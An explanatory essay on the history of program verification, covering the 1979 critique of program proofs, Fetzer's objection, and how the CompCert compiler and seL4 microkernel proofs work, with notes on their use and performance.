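# How the CompCert and seL4 proofs changed expectations of software verification, and what alignment research can learn from them

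## What was believed about program proofs before CompCert and seL4?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every input the specification covers. The idea is about as old as the programmable computer. *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) recounts that Alan Turing and John von Neumann each showed how to prove a small program correct in the 1940s. Proving a program large enough to be useful took much longer. Two projects of the 2000s became the standard examples of success. CompCert is a compiler, which translates programs written in C into processor instructions. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the innermost part of the system, which controls what every other program may do. *The HACMS Program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), an account of a US defence research programme, cites both as evidence that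 formal methods had begun to fulfil promises that had gone unmet for decades.

That history bears on whether one convincing result can change what researchers in a field think is possible. The answer matters to researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, because they have to divide their effort between ambitious demonstrations and smaller, incremental results. To say what CompCert and seL4 changed, we first need to know what people believed beforehand, and why.

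### A program that passes its tests and fails its proof

Gerwin Klein, who led the seL4 proof, gives a useful miniature. Klein (2009), in *Correct OS Kernel?*, considers a fragment of C that works on two whole numbers, x and y:

`if (x < y) z = x/y; else z = y/x;`

Suppose a programmer tests the program with x = 4, y = 2 and then with x = 8, y = 16. Both runs finish normally, and together they execute every line and take both branches, so the tests have full coverage by the usual measure. Yet the program divides by zero in the first branch when x = −1 and y = 0, and in the second when x = 0 and y = −1.

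A proof has to start from a specification, the precise statement of what the program should do. Here it might require that, for all whole numbers x and y that the machine can store, the fragment finish without error and leave in z the smaller number divided by the larger, with any fraction dropped. The proof then takes each branch in turn. In the first, x is less than y, and the proof must show that y is not zero. That does not follow, so the proof stops, and the place where it stops shows where the bug is. The second branch fails in the same way. A careful attempt also finds a fault beyond the two that Klein counts. With 32-bit integers, dividing −2,147,483,648 by −1 gives a result one larger than the largest integer that fits.

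The programmer can now add checks to the code or narrow the specification to positive numbers. With the narrower specification, the proof succeeds without any change to the code, but a caller who passes in zero no longer has a guarantee. The proof cannot show whether users wanted this narrower guarantee.

For larger programs, people write such proofs in a proof assistant, software such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean that mechanically checks every step. They usually aim to prove functional correctness, which means that the program does what its specification says and nothing else. This is much stronger than the absence of one kind of fault, such as division by zero. A proof still depends on a trusted computing base, meaning everything that must be right for the proof to apply. For the fragment above, that includes the compiler, the processor's division circuit and the proof checker.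 *Can Programs Be Verified?* (Rapaport 2012) quotes a passage in which Tony Hoare, one of the founders of the field, promised great confidence in a program's results only once people had established the correctness of the program, its compiler and the hardware.

### The case against, in 1979

Some early advocates wanted proof to replace testing. McCarthy (1985) compared debugging to checking a theorem by trying out numbers, and called the practice "a mathematical disgrace". He made the comparison in *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs*, a text for a talk he had last given in 1962.

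The best-known attack on this ambition came from De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They started from mathematics, where they argued that a written proof does little by itself to establish a theorem. They cited Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians publish some 200,000 theorems a year. Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. In another case, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object and exchanged proofs, but neither could discredit the other's. A third group later produced a proof that supported the American result. On their account, a theorem becomes credible after its proof is written, as colleagues listen to the proof, referees read it, and other mathematicians restate it in their own terms, generalise it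 and use it in their own work. Mistakes surface because people with their own reasons to care about the result re-examine the proof.

The 1979 paper "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" argued that program proofs don't get the attention mathematicians give to proofs of theorems. Proving even a tiny program correct can take dozens of pages of shallow steps, and nobody sketches such a proof on a napkin or explains it to a colleague. The paper concluded that a program proof therefore can't gain credibility gradually, and a programmer must either take it on faith or disbelieve it.

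They also had a complaint about specifications. No proof can establish that a formal specification matches what users informally want. Real specifications are also long and peculiar. The payroll of the French national railway, their extreme case, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. And programmers revise the specification and the program in light of each other, so the two stop being independent checks.

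The critics thought the verifiers' most attractive answer was that the method would scale up. Researchers would first verify small algorithms, with proofs short enough to read, and then build large systems from verified parts. De Millo and colleagues accepted that small algorithms could be verified, but not that large systems could be built this way. They cited an estimate that more than half the code in a production system consists of user interfaces and error messages, which have no tidy textbook specification. Because changing one line can break a program in unpredictable ways, they saw no reason to expect a proof to hold after even a one-line change. Real programs change all the time, so the verifier would have to keep starting again (the seL4 team did later find that such upkeep took a lot of effort). The critics concluded by asserting the "basic impossibility of verifying any system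 large enough and flexible enough" for real-world work, however high the stakes. They also noted that nobody had yet verified a working system, such as a Cobol program that prints real cheques.

These claims differ a good deal in strength. The record was indeed empty in 1979, and the forecast that nobody would read long program proofs has held up well. But the impossibility claim also depends on the premise that an unread proof is worthless, which is the weakest part of the argument.

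The paper still found a receptive audience. Allan Pomerantz, a manager in business computing, thanked the journal in a letter to the editor (1979) for explaining why he need not wait for formal proofs of his company's programs. Leslie Lamport, a specialist in concurrent programs, was more critical. Commenting later on his own *Letter to the Editor* (1979), he said the paper made excellent observations, but he objected that it compared sensible engineering without any verification to a view of verification held only by its most naive advocates, though he admitted there had been quite a few of them.

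### A checker in place of a reader

The natural reply is that a computer can check the proof instead. McCarthy had already said in his talk that the nature of proof makes this possible. In a proof assistant, a person constructs the argument and a checking program accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Users have to trust the checker, but they don't have to read the pages of tedious steps. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that AI systems can safely write proofs because a small checker will reject any nonsense they produce. Helwer (2026), in *The Changing Role of Finite-State Model Checking*, likewise sees little drawback in an incomprehensible AI-written proof, provided one trusts the proof system.

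De Millo and colleagues dismissed automatic verification. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to a verifier and comes back hours later to a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". They wrote that believing this result would be blind faith, and that in practice the verifier would never report it, because every sizeable program has faults. They also cited theorems showing that even the shortest formal proofs of some simple statements are impossibly long.

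This answer confuses finding a proof with checking one. Machines that could find proofs unaided were indeed far off in 1979, but a proof assistant only needs to check the proof, while people supply the ideas. The theorems about proof length concern the worst statements, and they do not settle how long the proof must be for a particular program whose author had reasons to think it would work. When a program has faults, a failed proof shows the programmer where to look, as in the division example, and the next attempt starts from a better program. A similar confusion persisted long after the paper. David Crocker (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, reported hearing several times that the halting problem makes it impossible to prove software correct. Turing's result rules out a single procedure that decides, for every program, whether it eventually stops, but it does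 not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program stops.

Mechanical checking does not answer the complaint about specifications. Kleppmann concedes that once proofs are easy to produce, the difficulty moves to stating the right property. In *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019) looked back at the paper he had co-written and asked who proves the specification correct. He also repeated that a good proof explains why something is true and helps people to prove new things. That is a fair description of what mathematicians want, but someone who depends on a kernel mostly wants assurance that it works, and an unread proof may provide it. Another contributor to the mailing-list discussion took roughly this view, agreeing that formal proofs of programs are impenetrable, but saw little reason to worry about it. People still have to read and argue over the specification, but it is usually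 far shorter than the proof.

### Fetzer's objection

The philosopher James Fetzer thought that De Millo and colleagues had reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) he distinguished algorithms from programs. An algorithm is a logical structure, and people can prove things about it conclusively. A program, in his sense, causes a physical machine to behave in a certain way, and only experience can show how a physical machine behaves, so no proof can guarantee what will happen when a program runs. Even if a proof about the division fragment were flawless, a processor with a defective circuit could still put the wrong number in z.

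Fetzer was attacking Hoare's claim that one can in principle find out all the consequences of running a program from its text, by deduction alone. Ten verification researchers replied in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), which called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had promised one in different words. He offered a choice between absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, and relative verification, which applies to machines but is never conclusive.

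The logician Jon Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, gave what still looks like the best resolution. He noticed that some of Fetzer's more thoughtful opponents had quietly retreated from Hoare's sentence by describing verification as an empirical science, and he thought they had given up more than they needed to. A correctness theorem is about a mathematical model of a computer, and it applies to the physical computer to the extent that the model fits. The same is true of any theorem that engineers apply to a bridge. Computers are if anything a favourable case, because people built them and understand them fairly well.

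Paulson (2025), in *The Philosophical Problem of Induction, and the Problem of Fetzer*, adds that Fetzer's objection works only against someone who wants to abandon testing altogether. He reports that the seL4 developers still test what their proof assumes, and also check by testing that the kernel's interface is the one they intended. The gap Fetzer identified between model and machine is therefore real but not fatal to verification. In practice, verifiers handle it by stating their trusted computing base, so that sceptics know where to look for problems.

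### Expectations around 2000

Practitioners at the turn of the century seem to have spent little time on these philosophical points. Klein recalls that enthusiasm faded after a burst of work on verified operating systems in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Researchers lacked mathematical descriptions of real programming languages, and software for checking proofs was only beginning to appear. Like controlled fusion power, full program verification came to seem permanently "about 30 years of research in the future".

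Meanwhile, software had improved without formal verification. Advocates had warned that bugs would make large systems fail unless programmers adopted formal methods. Cook (2018), in *Software Quality*, recalls that Hoare himself came to ask, "Why have twenty years of pessimistic predictions been falsified?" A manager who saw unverified systems growing and working had no pressing reason to care whether proofs were possible.

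Alastair Donaldson (2026), who began research in formal methods in 2003, remembers a fellow doctoral student at Glasgow telling him that "nobody is ever going to use this stuff". Later, at Oxford, a colleague in the same field advised him to leave it if he wanted his work to have impact. Donaldson attributes the lack of impact to problems of scale: proofs were too long, automatic tools ran out of capacity, real programming languages were too messy, and too few people had the skills. He eventually moved into fuzzing, which tests a program on very many automatically generated inputs, because it found bugs in large systems straight away.

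All of this is recollection, and some of it comes from interested parties. Klein was announcing a success, which looks larger if the field had been pessimistic beforehand, and two of the three people who wrote *The HACMS Program* worked at DARPA, which ran the programme. Donaldson had less reason to flatter the field, but the remarks he reports are about use, and someone who accepted that a large proof was feasible could still have made them.

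### Three beliefs that need different evidence

One belief was that nobody could prove a realistic system correct. A single example would refute this, provided the doubters accepted it as realistic. Small verified systems, including an operating-system kernel called KIT, already existed by the end of the 1980s, so a new example would have to be useful enough that people would choose to run it.

Another belief was that proof ruins performance. It had a sound basis, because simple algorithms, restrictive languages and run-time checks make a proof easier but can slow the program. Klein gives an example from seL4, where some memory accesses are safe only because of deep properties of the algorithm. An automatic analysis tool would accept them only if the programmers added redundant checks, which designers of a fast kernel want to avoid. One verified system can refute this belief too, but its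 developers have to compare its performance with that of good unverified competitors.

The third belief, that proof costs too much, is harder to disprove, because a proof can succeed and still be too expensive. De Millo and colleagues described verifiers who had already fallen back on a few critical uses, such as air-traffic control and missile systems, where any expense might be justified. A handful of expensive successes would be consistent with that description. Changing this belief requires knowing what a proof cost, what the same money would have bought in testing, and whether the next proof cost less. When Klein announced the seL4 proof in 2009, he was still arguing against the common view of verification as expensive work for large teams of experts. Ten years later, Lipton quoted the Harvard computer scientist Harry Lewis as saying that formal verification of large software systems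 was "still a rarity", although hardware designers used verification techniques widely.

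## What does the CompCert proof show, and how does it work?

CompCert showed that researchers could prove a realistic compiler correct without making the compiled programs too slow to use. Xavier Leroy of the French research institute INRIA led the project, which publicly released the compiler in March 2008.

The first compiler proof, published in 1967, covered a translator for arithmetic expressions, and a machine-checked version followed in 1972. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy (2009) aimed for a compiler that makers of critical embedded software could adopt. It had to accept most of C and produce reasonably fast code for a processor they already used. He chose the PowerPC because it was popular in aircraft.

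Proving a compiler correct is also useful because a compiler bug can introduce errors into a program whose source code has been proved correct. Some makers of critical software dealt with this risk by turning off the compiler's optimisations and checking the generated assembly code by hand, which took time and made the software slower.

### The theorem

S stands for a source program and T for the compiled program. A behaviour B records all of a program's input and output, and whether it stops, runs forever or "goes wrong" by doing something the language leaves undefined. S ⇓ B means that S can run with behaviour B.

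One might ask for S and T to have exactly the same behaviours, but Leroy explains why that is too strict. C lets the compiler choose the order in which it evaluates parts of some expressions, so S may have several behaviours where T has one. A compiler may also delete a division whose result nobody uses. If that division would have been by zero, S goes wrong and T does not. The theorem therefore has this form:

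The CompCert proof shows that if the compiler turns a source program S into a compiled program T without reporting an error, and no behaviour of S goes wrong, then every observable behaviour of T is also a possible behaviour of S.

The compiled program T can do only what the source program S allows. This property is called semantic preservation, and it is a case of refinement, the relation in which a more abstract description allows every behaviour of a detailed system. Anything users have proved about all the behaviours of S therefore also holds for T, whatever their specification was. In his longer account, *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009), Leroy contrasts this with a weaker guarantee that covers one specification at a time. If the specification is "print a prime number", the weaker guarantee would let a compiler turn a program that prints 7 into one that prints 11, which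 CompCert's theorem rules out.

The theorem does not guarantee that CompCert will compile any program at all, since a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. Leroy relies on ordinary testing to show that CompCert accepts the programs people care about. The theorem also gives no guarantee about speed, because the behaviours it covers do not include running time. The proof assumes unlimited memory, so a compiled program can still overflow its stack on a real machine.

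### Why the source program must not go wrong

*CompCert* (Kästner, Barrho and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of what happens without the condition on S. A program declares an array of two elements, numbered 0 and 1, and then writes the value 1 to element 2. The C standard gives this write no meaning, so it is called undefined behaviour. The value may land in unused space, and the program then finishes normally. It may instead overwrite the function's return address, so that the processor continues from address 1 with unpredictable effects. Or the optimiser may delete the write because nothing reads the array. The source program does not determine which of these outcomes is right, so the compiler has no defined behaviour to preserve.

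The division fragment in the previous section has the same problem. Division by zero is undefined in C, so even a perfectly verified compiler offers no protection when x = −1 and y = 0. Someone has to show separately that the source program never performs an undefined operation. One CompCert user, the engine maker MTU, does this with Astrée, an analysis tool designed to report every possible run-time error, which means it also raises some false alarms.

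Kästner and colleagues state a slightly stronger form of the theorem, which also covers programs that go wrong. Each behaviour of the compiled program T must either be one that the source program S allows or "improve" on one by replacing undefined behaviour with something more defined. T must therefore match S up to the point where S goes wrong.

### Matching steps: replacing 3 + 4 by 7

This theorem about the whole compiler was proved in parts. CompCert translates a program in a series of passes, each of which makes a limited change and outputs the result in an intermediate language. In 2009 it had 14 passes and 8 intermediate languages, and by 2018 it had 20 passes and 11 languages. Many of the languages differ only slightly, because Leroy found it easier to give each variation its own definition.

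Each of CompCert's languages has a formal semantics, the rules that determine how a running program moves from one state to the next. A state consists mainly of the current point in the program and the contents of registers and memory. To prove a pass correct, one defines when a state s of the program before the pass matches a state t of the program after it. Initial and final states must match. The main part of the proof shows that whenever s matches t and s moves to s′, t can move to some t′ with the same input and output, and s′ matches t′. Computer scientists call this a simulation diagram. Once it holds for every kind of step, induction extends it to whole executions.

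Consider a pass that works out constants in advance, applied to a four-line program. (This is a simplified version of what CompCert does.)

| Point | Before the pass | After the pass | Result of the step in both programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ← 3 | a ← 3 | a = 3 |
| 2 | b ← 4 | b ← 4 | a = 3, b = 4 |
| 3 | c ← a + b | c ← 7 | a = 3, b = 4, c = 7 |
| 4 | print c | print c | output 7 |

For this pass, two states match if they are at the same point with the same registers and memory, and if every register the compiler has marked as a known constant does hold that constant. The proof is trivial except at point 3. In the original program, the rule for arithmetic evaluates a + b on the current registers, stores the result in c and moves to point 4. CompCert's semantics defines integer addition modulo 2³², so the result is 7. The new program stores the constant 7 in c and also moves to point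 4, so the states match again. Each step of the original program corresponds to exactly one step of the new program.

The proof must show that, for any two known values m and n, the number the compiler wrote into the program equals m + n modulo 2³². If the programmer had forgotten that machine integers wrap around, the compiler would replace 4,294,967,295 + 1 with 4,294,967,296, but the machine would produce 0. The proof would then fail at this step.

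Later passes need looser definitions of matching. After the change, nothing reads a or b, so the pass that assigns hardware registers can replace the first two instructions with no-ops, which do nothing. The two programs then hold different values in a and b. For this pass, Leroy requires the values to match only in live registers, meaning those whose current values the program may still read. Since a and b are never live in the new program, the proof still works, and each step of one program still matches one step of the other.

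If another pass then removes the no-ops, two steps of the earlier program correspond to no steps of the later one. Leroy's longer account explains why the proof can't simply allow this. If any step could correspond to no step, a program that loops forever without output and a faulty translation that is stuck would satisfy every diagram, even though only the first runs forever. The proof therefore gives each state of the earlier program a measure that must decrease whenever the later program takes no step. Here the measure could be the number of no-ops left before the next real instruction, which falls from 2 to 1 to 0. Since the measure can't decrease forever, the later program must eventually take a step.

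### From single passes to the whole compiler

The proofs for the individual passes are straightforward to combine. If two consecutive passes each preserve behaviour, then so does running them in sequence. The intermediate languages therefore don't appear in the final theorem. A mistake in defining one of them might make a proof impossible, but could not make the theorem false.

The diagrams prove the converse of what users need. They follow the source program and show that T can do whatever S does, but T might also have behaviours that S does not allow. Leroy proved this easier direction and then used the fact that the target language is deterministic, so T has only one behaviour once its environment's responses are fixed. If S never goes wrong and has behaviour B, the diagrams give T ⇓ B. T has no other behaviour, so S allows everything T can do.

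The shortcut works only for single-threaded assembly code, and Leroy listed programs whose threads share memory as future work. The 2009 source language, a large subset of C called Clight, also had to be deterministic, so its definition fixed the order of evaluation, which the C standard leaves open.

### Proving the checker, not the search

Some parts of a compiler are very hard to prove correct directly, and register allocation is the clearest example. Intermediate programs can use any number of registers, but a processor has only a few, so the compiler has to decide which values can share one. In the original four-line program, a and b are both needed just before the addition, so they must not share. The compiler builds a graph with an edge between every pair of values that conflict like this, then "colours" it so that connected values get different registers or different slots in memory.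 Good colourings are hard to find, and the heuristics for finding them are complicated.

Leroy did not prove the heuristic correct. It is ordinary OCaml code, and its output goes to a small checker written and proved correct in the proof assistant. The checker verifies that no two conflicting values share a location and that each value has the right kind of register. If either condition fails, compilation stops. A bug in the heuristic can therefore make CompCert reject a program or produce slower code, but it can't lead to wrong code that passes the check. This design applies the distinction between finding and checking, which De Millo and colleagues missed in 1979, inside the compiler. Leroy notes that the approach is worthwhile when the checker is much simpler than the algorithm, as it often is for advanced optimisations. He preferred a direct proof for simpler translations.

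Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) point out in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* that the proof assistant treats the outside code as a mathematical function, which always gives the same output for the same input. But CompCert's register allocator keeps some global variables, so two runs on the same input might give different outputs. They think it unlikely that this could cause a wrong compilation, but say it is not obviously impossible.

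### Size and speed

Leroy wrote the verified parts of the compiler and their proofs in Rocq. Rocq then translates the compiler into OCaml code, which is compiled into the program people run. In 2009 the development was about 42,000 lines long, excluding comments and blank lines. The compiler made up 14% of that (about 6,000 lines), the semantics of the languages 10%, and the proofs 76%. Donaldson calculates that this is more than five lines of proof for each line of compiler. By 2018 the total had grown to about 100,000 lines.

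People need to review only a small fraction of this, mainly the semantics of Clight (about 1,100 lines), the semantics of the assembly language, and shared definitions such as the memory model.

Leroy compared the speed of CompCert's compiled code with that of GCC 4.0.1, a widely used free compiler, on a PowerPC machine. CompCert's code ran more than twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code, which was the relevant comparison for makers of critical software who had switched optimisation off. On average, it was 7% slower than GCC's code at the first level of optimisation and 12% slower than at the second. Leroy had to assemble his own test programs because the standard ones used features of C that CompCert did not yet support, and he warned that the set was too small for firm conclusions. Even so, the results suggest that a compiler can be proved correct without making the code it produces much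 slower.

### What was left unproved, and what still is

The 2009 theorem covered the compilation steps between parsing a program and assembling it into binary code. The CompCert project's news page describes how later versions extended the theorem.

| Part | Position in 2009 | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Unproved | Proved since 2014, except for an unproved "pre-parser" |
| Type checker | Unproved | Proved since 2015, though an earlier stage that adds types is not |
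| Floating-point arithmetic | Not fully formalised | Formalised and proved since 2012 |
| Programs in several files | Outside the theorem | Inside it since 2016 |
| Bit fields (numbers packed into part of a word) | Not in the proved core | In it since 2021 |
| Assembler and linker | Trusted | Still unproved; a separate tool can compare their output with CompCert's |
| Rocq, its translation to OCaml, and OCaml itself | Trusted | Still trusted |

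The comparison tool, called Valex, disassembles the executable and checks that it matches the assembly code CompCert produced. In 2018 it worked only for PowerPC programs.

Monniaux and Boulmé cite a count of about one critical bug a year in Rocq, but they consider it highly unlikely that someone would accidentally use such a bug to prove a wrong optimisation correct without inspection or testing catching the mistake. Leroy ranked the proof assistant as probably the least of his concerns. He thought the most delicate question was whether the formal semantics of C agrees with the standard and with what programmers expect. CompCert has had small errors of this sort. In one, a program had a global array `t` of three bytes, then declared inside a function a new `t` of four bytes and an array `s` of the same size as `t`. The standard gives `s` four bytes, but CompCert gave it three.

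The other weak spot is near the end of the chain. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) lists an "assembly expansion" step among the trusted parts. In this step, unproved OCaml code turns a few compound instructions, such as copying a block of memory, into real ones. Code compiled by CompCert also has to follow the same calling conventions as any libraries built with another compiler. Outside testers have found bugs in unproved parts of this kind.

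### Who uses it

AbsInt, a German company, has sold CompCert commercially since 2015 under a licence from INRIA. MTU uses it for the software that controls emergency diesel generators in nuclear power plants. Kästner and colleagues, who include CompCert's developers and its vendor, report that estimated worst-case processor load fell by about 28% compared with MTU's previous compiler, and worst-case stack use by about 40%. The old compiler ran with optimisation off, so these figures show what MTU gained from feeling able to turn optimisation on, not that CompCert optimises better than its competitors. MTU still tested the finished system extensively and used separate tools to bound running time and stack use, which the theorem does not cover.

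Framatome, which builds reactor protection systems, uses CompCert in its TELEPERM XS platform. Engineers draw diagrams of control functions, a generator turns the diagrams into C, an independent program checks the C against the diagrams, and CompCert compiles it. Berard and Kreckel (2026), in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, found that CompCert handled the long runs of small memory copies common in the generated code badly. None of its optimisations touched the copies, and the unproved expansion step then turned them into inefficient instructions. In a research version called Chamois-CompCert, they merged neighbouring copies and replaced most of the expansion with a proved one. The affected functions ran 1.64 times as fast on average, and 1.9 times as fast after they also changed the code generator. The new version produces faster code and has more of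 its compilation proved, but Framatome has not yet put the improvement into its product.

Aviation, the industry Leroy had in mind when he chose the PowerPC, took longer. Eighteen years after CompCert's first public release, AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) announced CompCert's approval for a computer on the ATR 42 and 72, two regional airliners. According to the company, this was the first time that using a compiler could earn credit towards certifying critical avionics software. Verifying the source code can now replace some of the tests that engineers would otherwise run on the compiled code.

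The seL4 team was an obvious potential user of CompCert but decided against it. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser, seL4's lead designer, explaining that compiling the kernel with CompCert would not give a complete chain of proof. The seL4 proofs use a different proof assistant with a different logic, and his team could not be certain that both projects assumed the same meaning for C. He considered it safer to compile the kernel with GCC and then check the binary against the source.

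## What does the seL4 proof show, and how does it work?

The seL4 theorem shows that the C code of a single program, the kernel itself, does only what a written specification allows, whereas Leroy's theorem covers every program that CompCert compiles. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, Klein's team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, finished the proof on 29 July 2009, when it removed the last "sorry". In the proof assistant Isabelle, "sorry" marks a theorem that is assumed without a complete proof.

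### Why a microkernel was small enough

A kernel runs in the processor's privileged mode, with unlimited access to the hardware, so a single bug in it can crash or compromise every program on the machine. Heiser (2026) says in *seL4* that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. At the usual estimate of one to three bugs per thousand lines, they must contain thousands of bugs.

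A microkernel contains only the functions that cannot work outside privileged mode. Device drivers, file systems and network software run as ordinary programs, and the kernel isolates them from one another. seL4 provides threads, address spaces (the memory each program can use), message passing between programs, and capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that gives its holder certain rights over one object, such as the right to send messages through a particular channel.

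In 2009 seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. Heiser reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. A conventional kernel is typically about a thousand times larger than a microkernel, so if its specification grew in proportion, proving it correct would take about a million times the effort. Dividing a system into independent modules would reduce that figure, but seL4 gained little from modularity. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) points out that shrinking a kernel so drastically leaves parts that depend heavily on one another.

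### A prototype that both groups could use

Kernel developers usually start from hardware details to make the kernel fast, while people who write proofs prefer to start from a simple model and add detail later. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a compromise based on Haskell, a programming language in which programs look much like mathematical definitions.

The developers first wrote the kernel as a working Haskell program and connected it to a hardware simulator. They could then test whether the design was usable by running ordinary compiled programs on it, including part of an existing embedded operating system. A tool translated the same Haskell code into Isabelle, where the proof team could reason about it. When a proof failed, the two groups could discuss how to change the design and how the change would affect performance.

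The Haskell program could not be the finished kernel because it needed supporting software much bigger than seL4 itself, including a garbage collector, which makes timing hard to predict. So the developers rewrote the design by hand in C. The final theorem relates this C code to definitions inside Isabelle, not to the Haskell program, so a mistake in translating the Haskell could not make the theorem false.

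The developers also restricted the kernel's design and code to make the proof easier. seL4 keeps interrupts off most of the time it is running and checks for them only at a few chosen points. If one is waiting, the kernel abandons the current operation, handles the interrupt and restarts the operation. The proof team therefore never had to consider other code running halfway through an operation. In the C code, the developers avoided `goto`, calls through function pointers, and taking the address of a local variable. Klein and colleagues found that such restrictions often led to a cleaner design and seldom slowed the kernel.

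### Three descriptions of one kernel

The seL4 proof uses three descriptions of the kernel, written in Isabelle, each more detailed than the one before. The differences are easy to see in how they describe the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which thread runs next.

| Description | How the kernel chooses the next thread | Size of the whole description in Isabelle |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | Take any runnable thread, or the idle thread | 4,900 lines |
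| Executable specification (from the Haskell) | Search the queues from the highest priority down and take the first runnable thread | 13,000 lines |
| C code | Make the same search using arrays, pointers and packed bits | 15,000 lines |

The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one, and that the C code refines the executable specification. The C code therefore refines the abstract specification.

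The seL4 proofs match states step by step, as CompCert's do, but in the opposite direction. Leroy could start from the source program because the compiled program has only one possible behaviour. This would not work for seL4, because the team deliberately wrote an abstract specification that allows behaviours the C code never produces. They had to show that, for each step of the more detailed description, the more abstract one allows a matching step.

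### The scheduler, step by step

For example, a machine might have three threads. The sensor thread has priority 200 but is waiting for a message. The motor thread, with priority 200, and the logging thread, with priority 100, are both ready to run. In this state, the abstract specification allows the kernel to switch to the motor thread, the logging thread or the idle thread, which does nothing.

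In the executable specification, the kernel searches the queues from the highest priority down. At priority 200, it first finds the sensor thread, which is not runnable, so it removes that thread from the queue. It then finds the motor thread, which is runnable, and switches to it.

To prove refinement, the team has to show that this result is one of the three the abstract specification allows. It is, because the kernel checked that the motor thread was runnable before switching to it. The abstract and concrete states must also match afterwards. Removing the sensor thread from a queue doesn't break this match, because the abstract scheduler has no queues.

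The argument also depends on every queue entry pointing to a thread. If an entry pointed to memory that the kernel had since reused for something else, the kernel would treat whatever was there as a thread. The proof must rule this out for every state the kernel can reach.

The proof about the C code catches more mundane mistakes. Klein and colleagues print the function that changes a thread's priority. It reads the old priority, takes the thread out of the old queue, adds it to the new queue if it is runnable, and then records the new priority. If a programmer recorded the new priority first, the function would look for the thread in the wrong queue. The executable specification would still use the right one, so the proof would fail at that point. The team also had to prove that every pointer the code follows is non-null and correctly aligned.

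The abstract specification always allows the scheduler to choose the idle thread, so a kernel that never ran anything else would satisfy the scheduling part of it. Only the executable specification contains the rule about priorities, so someone who needs to know that an urgent thread will run first has to reason from that specification rather than the simpler abstract one.

### What the theorem implies

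The proof makes almost no assumptions about the programs that run on seL4. It allows them to change any memory they can access, in any way, so the theorem covers even buggy and malicious programs. Under the proof's assumptions, no system call can make the kernel follow a null pointer, overflow a buffer or enter an infinite loop.

The theorem also makes later proofs easier. Many useful properties have the form "if P is true before a system call, Q is true after it". If someone proves such a property of the abstract specification, it holds for the C code too, so they can work with a description a third as long as the code.

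No C code is left out of the proof by accident. The seL4 forum post *Which code is verified?* explains that Isabelle reads the whole kernel as one file, and that every function in it has a proof, is covered by an explicit assumption, or is never called by the running kernel.

### Why invariants took most of the work

The fact about queue entries is an invariant, a statement that is true before and after every system call. The team proved more than 150 of them. A simple one is that no two kernel objects overlap in memory. The hardest show why particular shortcuts in the code are safe.

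One of seL4's shortcuts is in how it reuses memory. A program can hold an "untyped" capability to a region of free memory and turn part of the region into kernel objects, such as thread records. The kernel keeps a tree that shows which capability came from which. Before it reuses the region, it must check that nothing still refers to an object there. Searching all of memory would be slow, so the kernel only checks whether the untyped capability has any children in the tree, which takes a simple pointer comparison.

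In simplified form, this is enough because of three invariants:

- If an object contains references to other objects, there is a capability to it somewhere.
- Every capability to an object in the region descends from the region's untyped capability.
- If object x refers to object y, then y contains a reference that leads back to x.

If the untyped capability has no children, the second invariant implies that there are no capabilities to objects in the region. The first invariant then implies that those objects contain no references. Nothing outside the region can still refer to them, because the third invariant would then require them to contain a reference leading back. The kernel can therefore reuse the memory safely.

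The proof takes a lot of work because it must show that every kernel operation preserves every invariant, including operations that seem unrelated to it. A faulty pointer anywhere in the kernel could corrupt a scheduler queue. Code that adds an item to a linked list also breaks the list's invariant for a few instructions, and the proof has to keep track of this until the code restores the invariant.

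In the proof linking the two specifications, proving invariants took about 80% of the effort, and showing that the specifications correspond took the other 20%. The proof about the C code could reuse these invariants and went much faster. UCLA Secure Unix, a 1970s kernel project that finished about a fifth of its proofs, had also found that invariants took most of the work.

### The bugs the team found

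While proving that the executable specification refines the abstract one, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. About half dealt with bugs in the algorithms or the design, such as missing checks on user input, and the rest made the proof easier.

Student projects and an attempt to run seL4 on Intel processors had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before the team began verifying it in earnest, and verification uncovered another 144. None of these came from a flawed algorithm, because the team had already proved the algorithms correct. Most were typing mistakes, misreadings of the specification, or places a programmer had forgotten to update. For example, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is active, but one piece of code checked for zero. Many of these small mistakes could have crashed the kernel or created a security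 hole.

The counts of 144 and 16 don't fairly compare proof with testing, because the students were using a new kernel rather than hunting systematically for its faults. More testing would surely have found some of the 144. The executable specification provides better evidence. The team had tested it fairly well by running programs on the Haskell version, yet the proof still turned up a surprising number of simple typos.

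### Speed

Programs on a microkernel constantly send each other messages, so developers judge a microkernel mainly by how fast it delivers them. Klein and colleagues measured 224 processor cycles for a one-way message in seL4. On the same hardware, OKL4, an unverified kernel from the same family, took 206 cycles with hand-optimised assembly code and 756 with its ordinary C code. seL4 was therefore about 9% slower than the assembly version of OKL4, which was very fast. The UCLA researchers had reported that simplifying their kernel for the proof made it about ten times slower.

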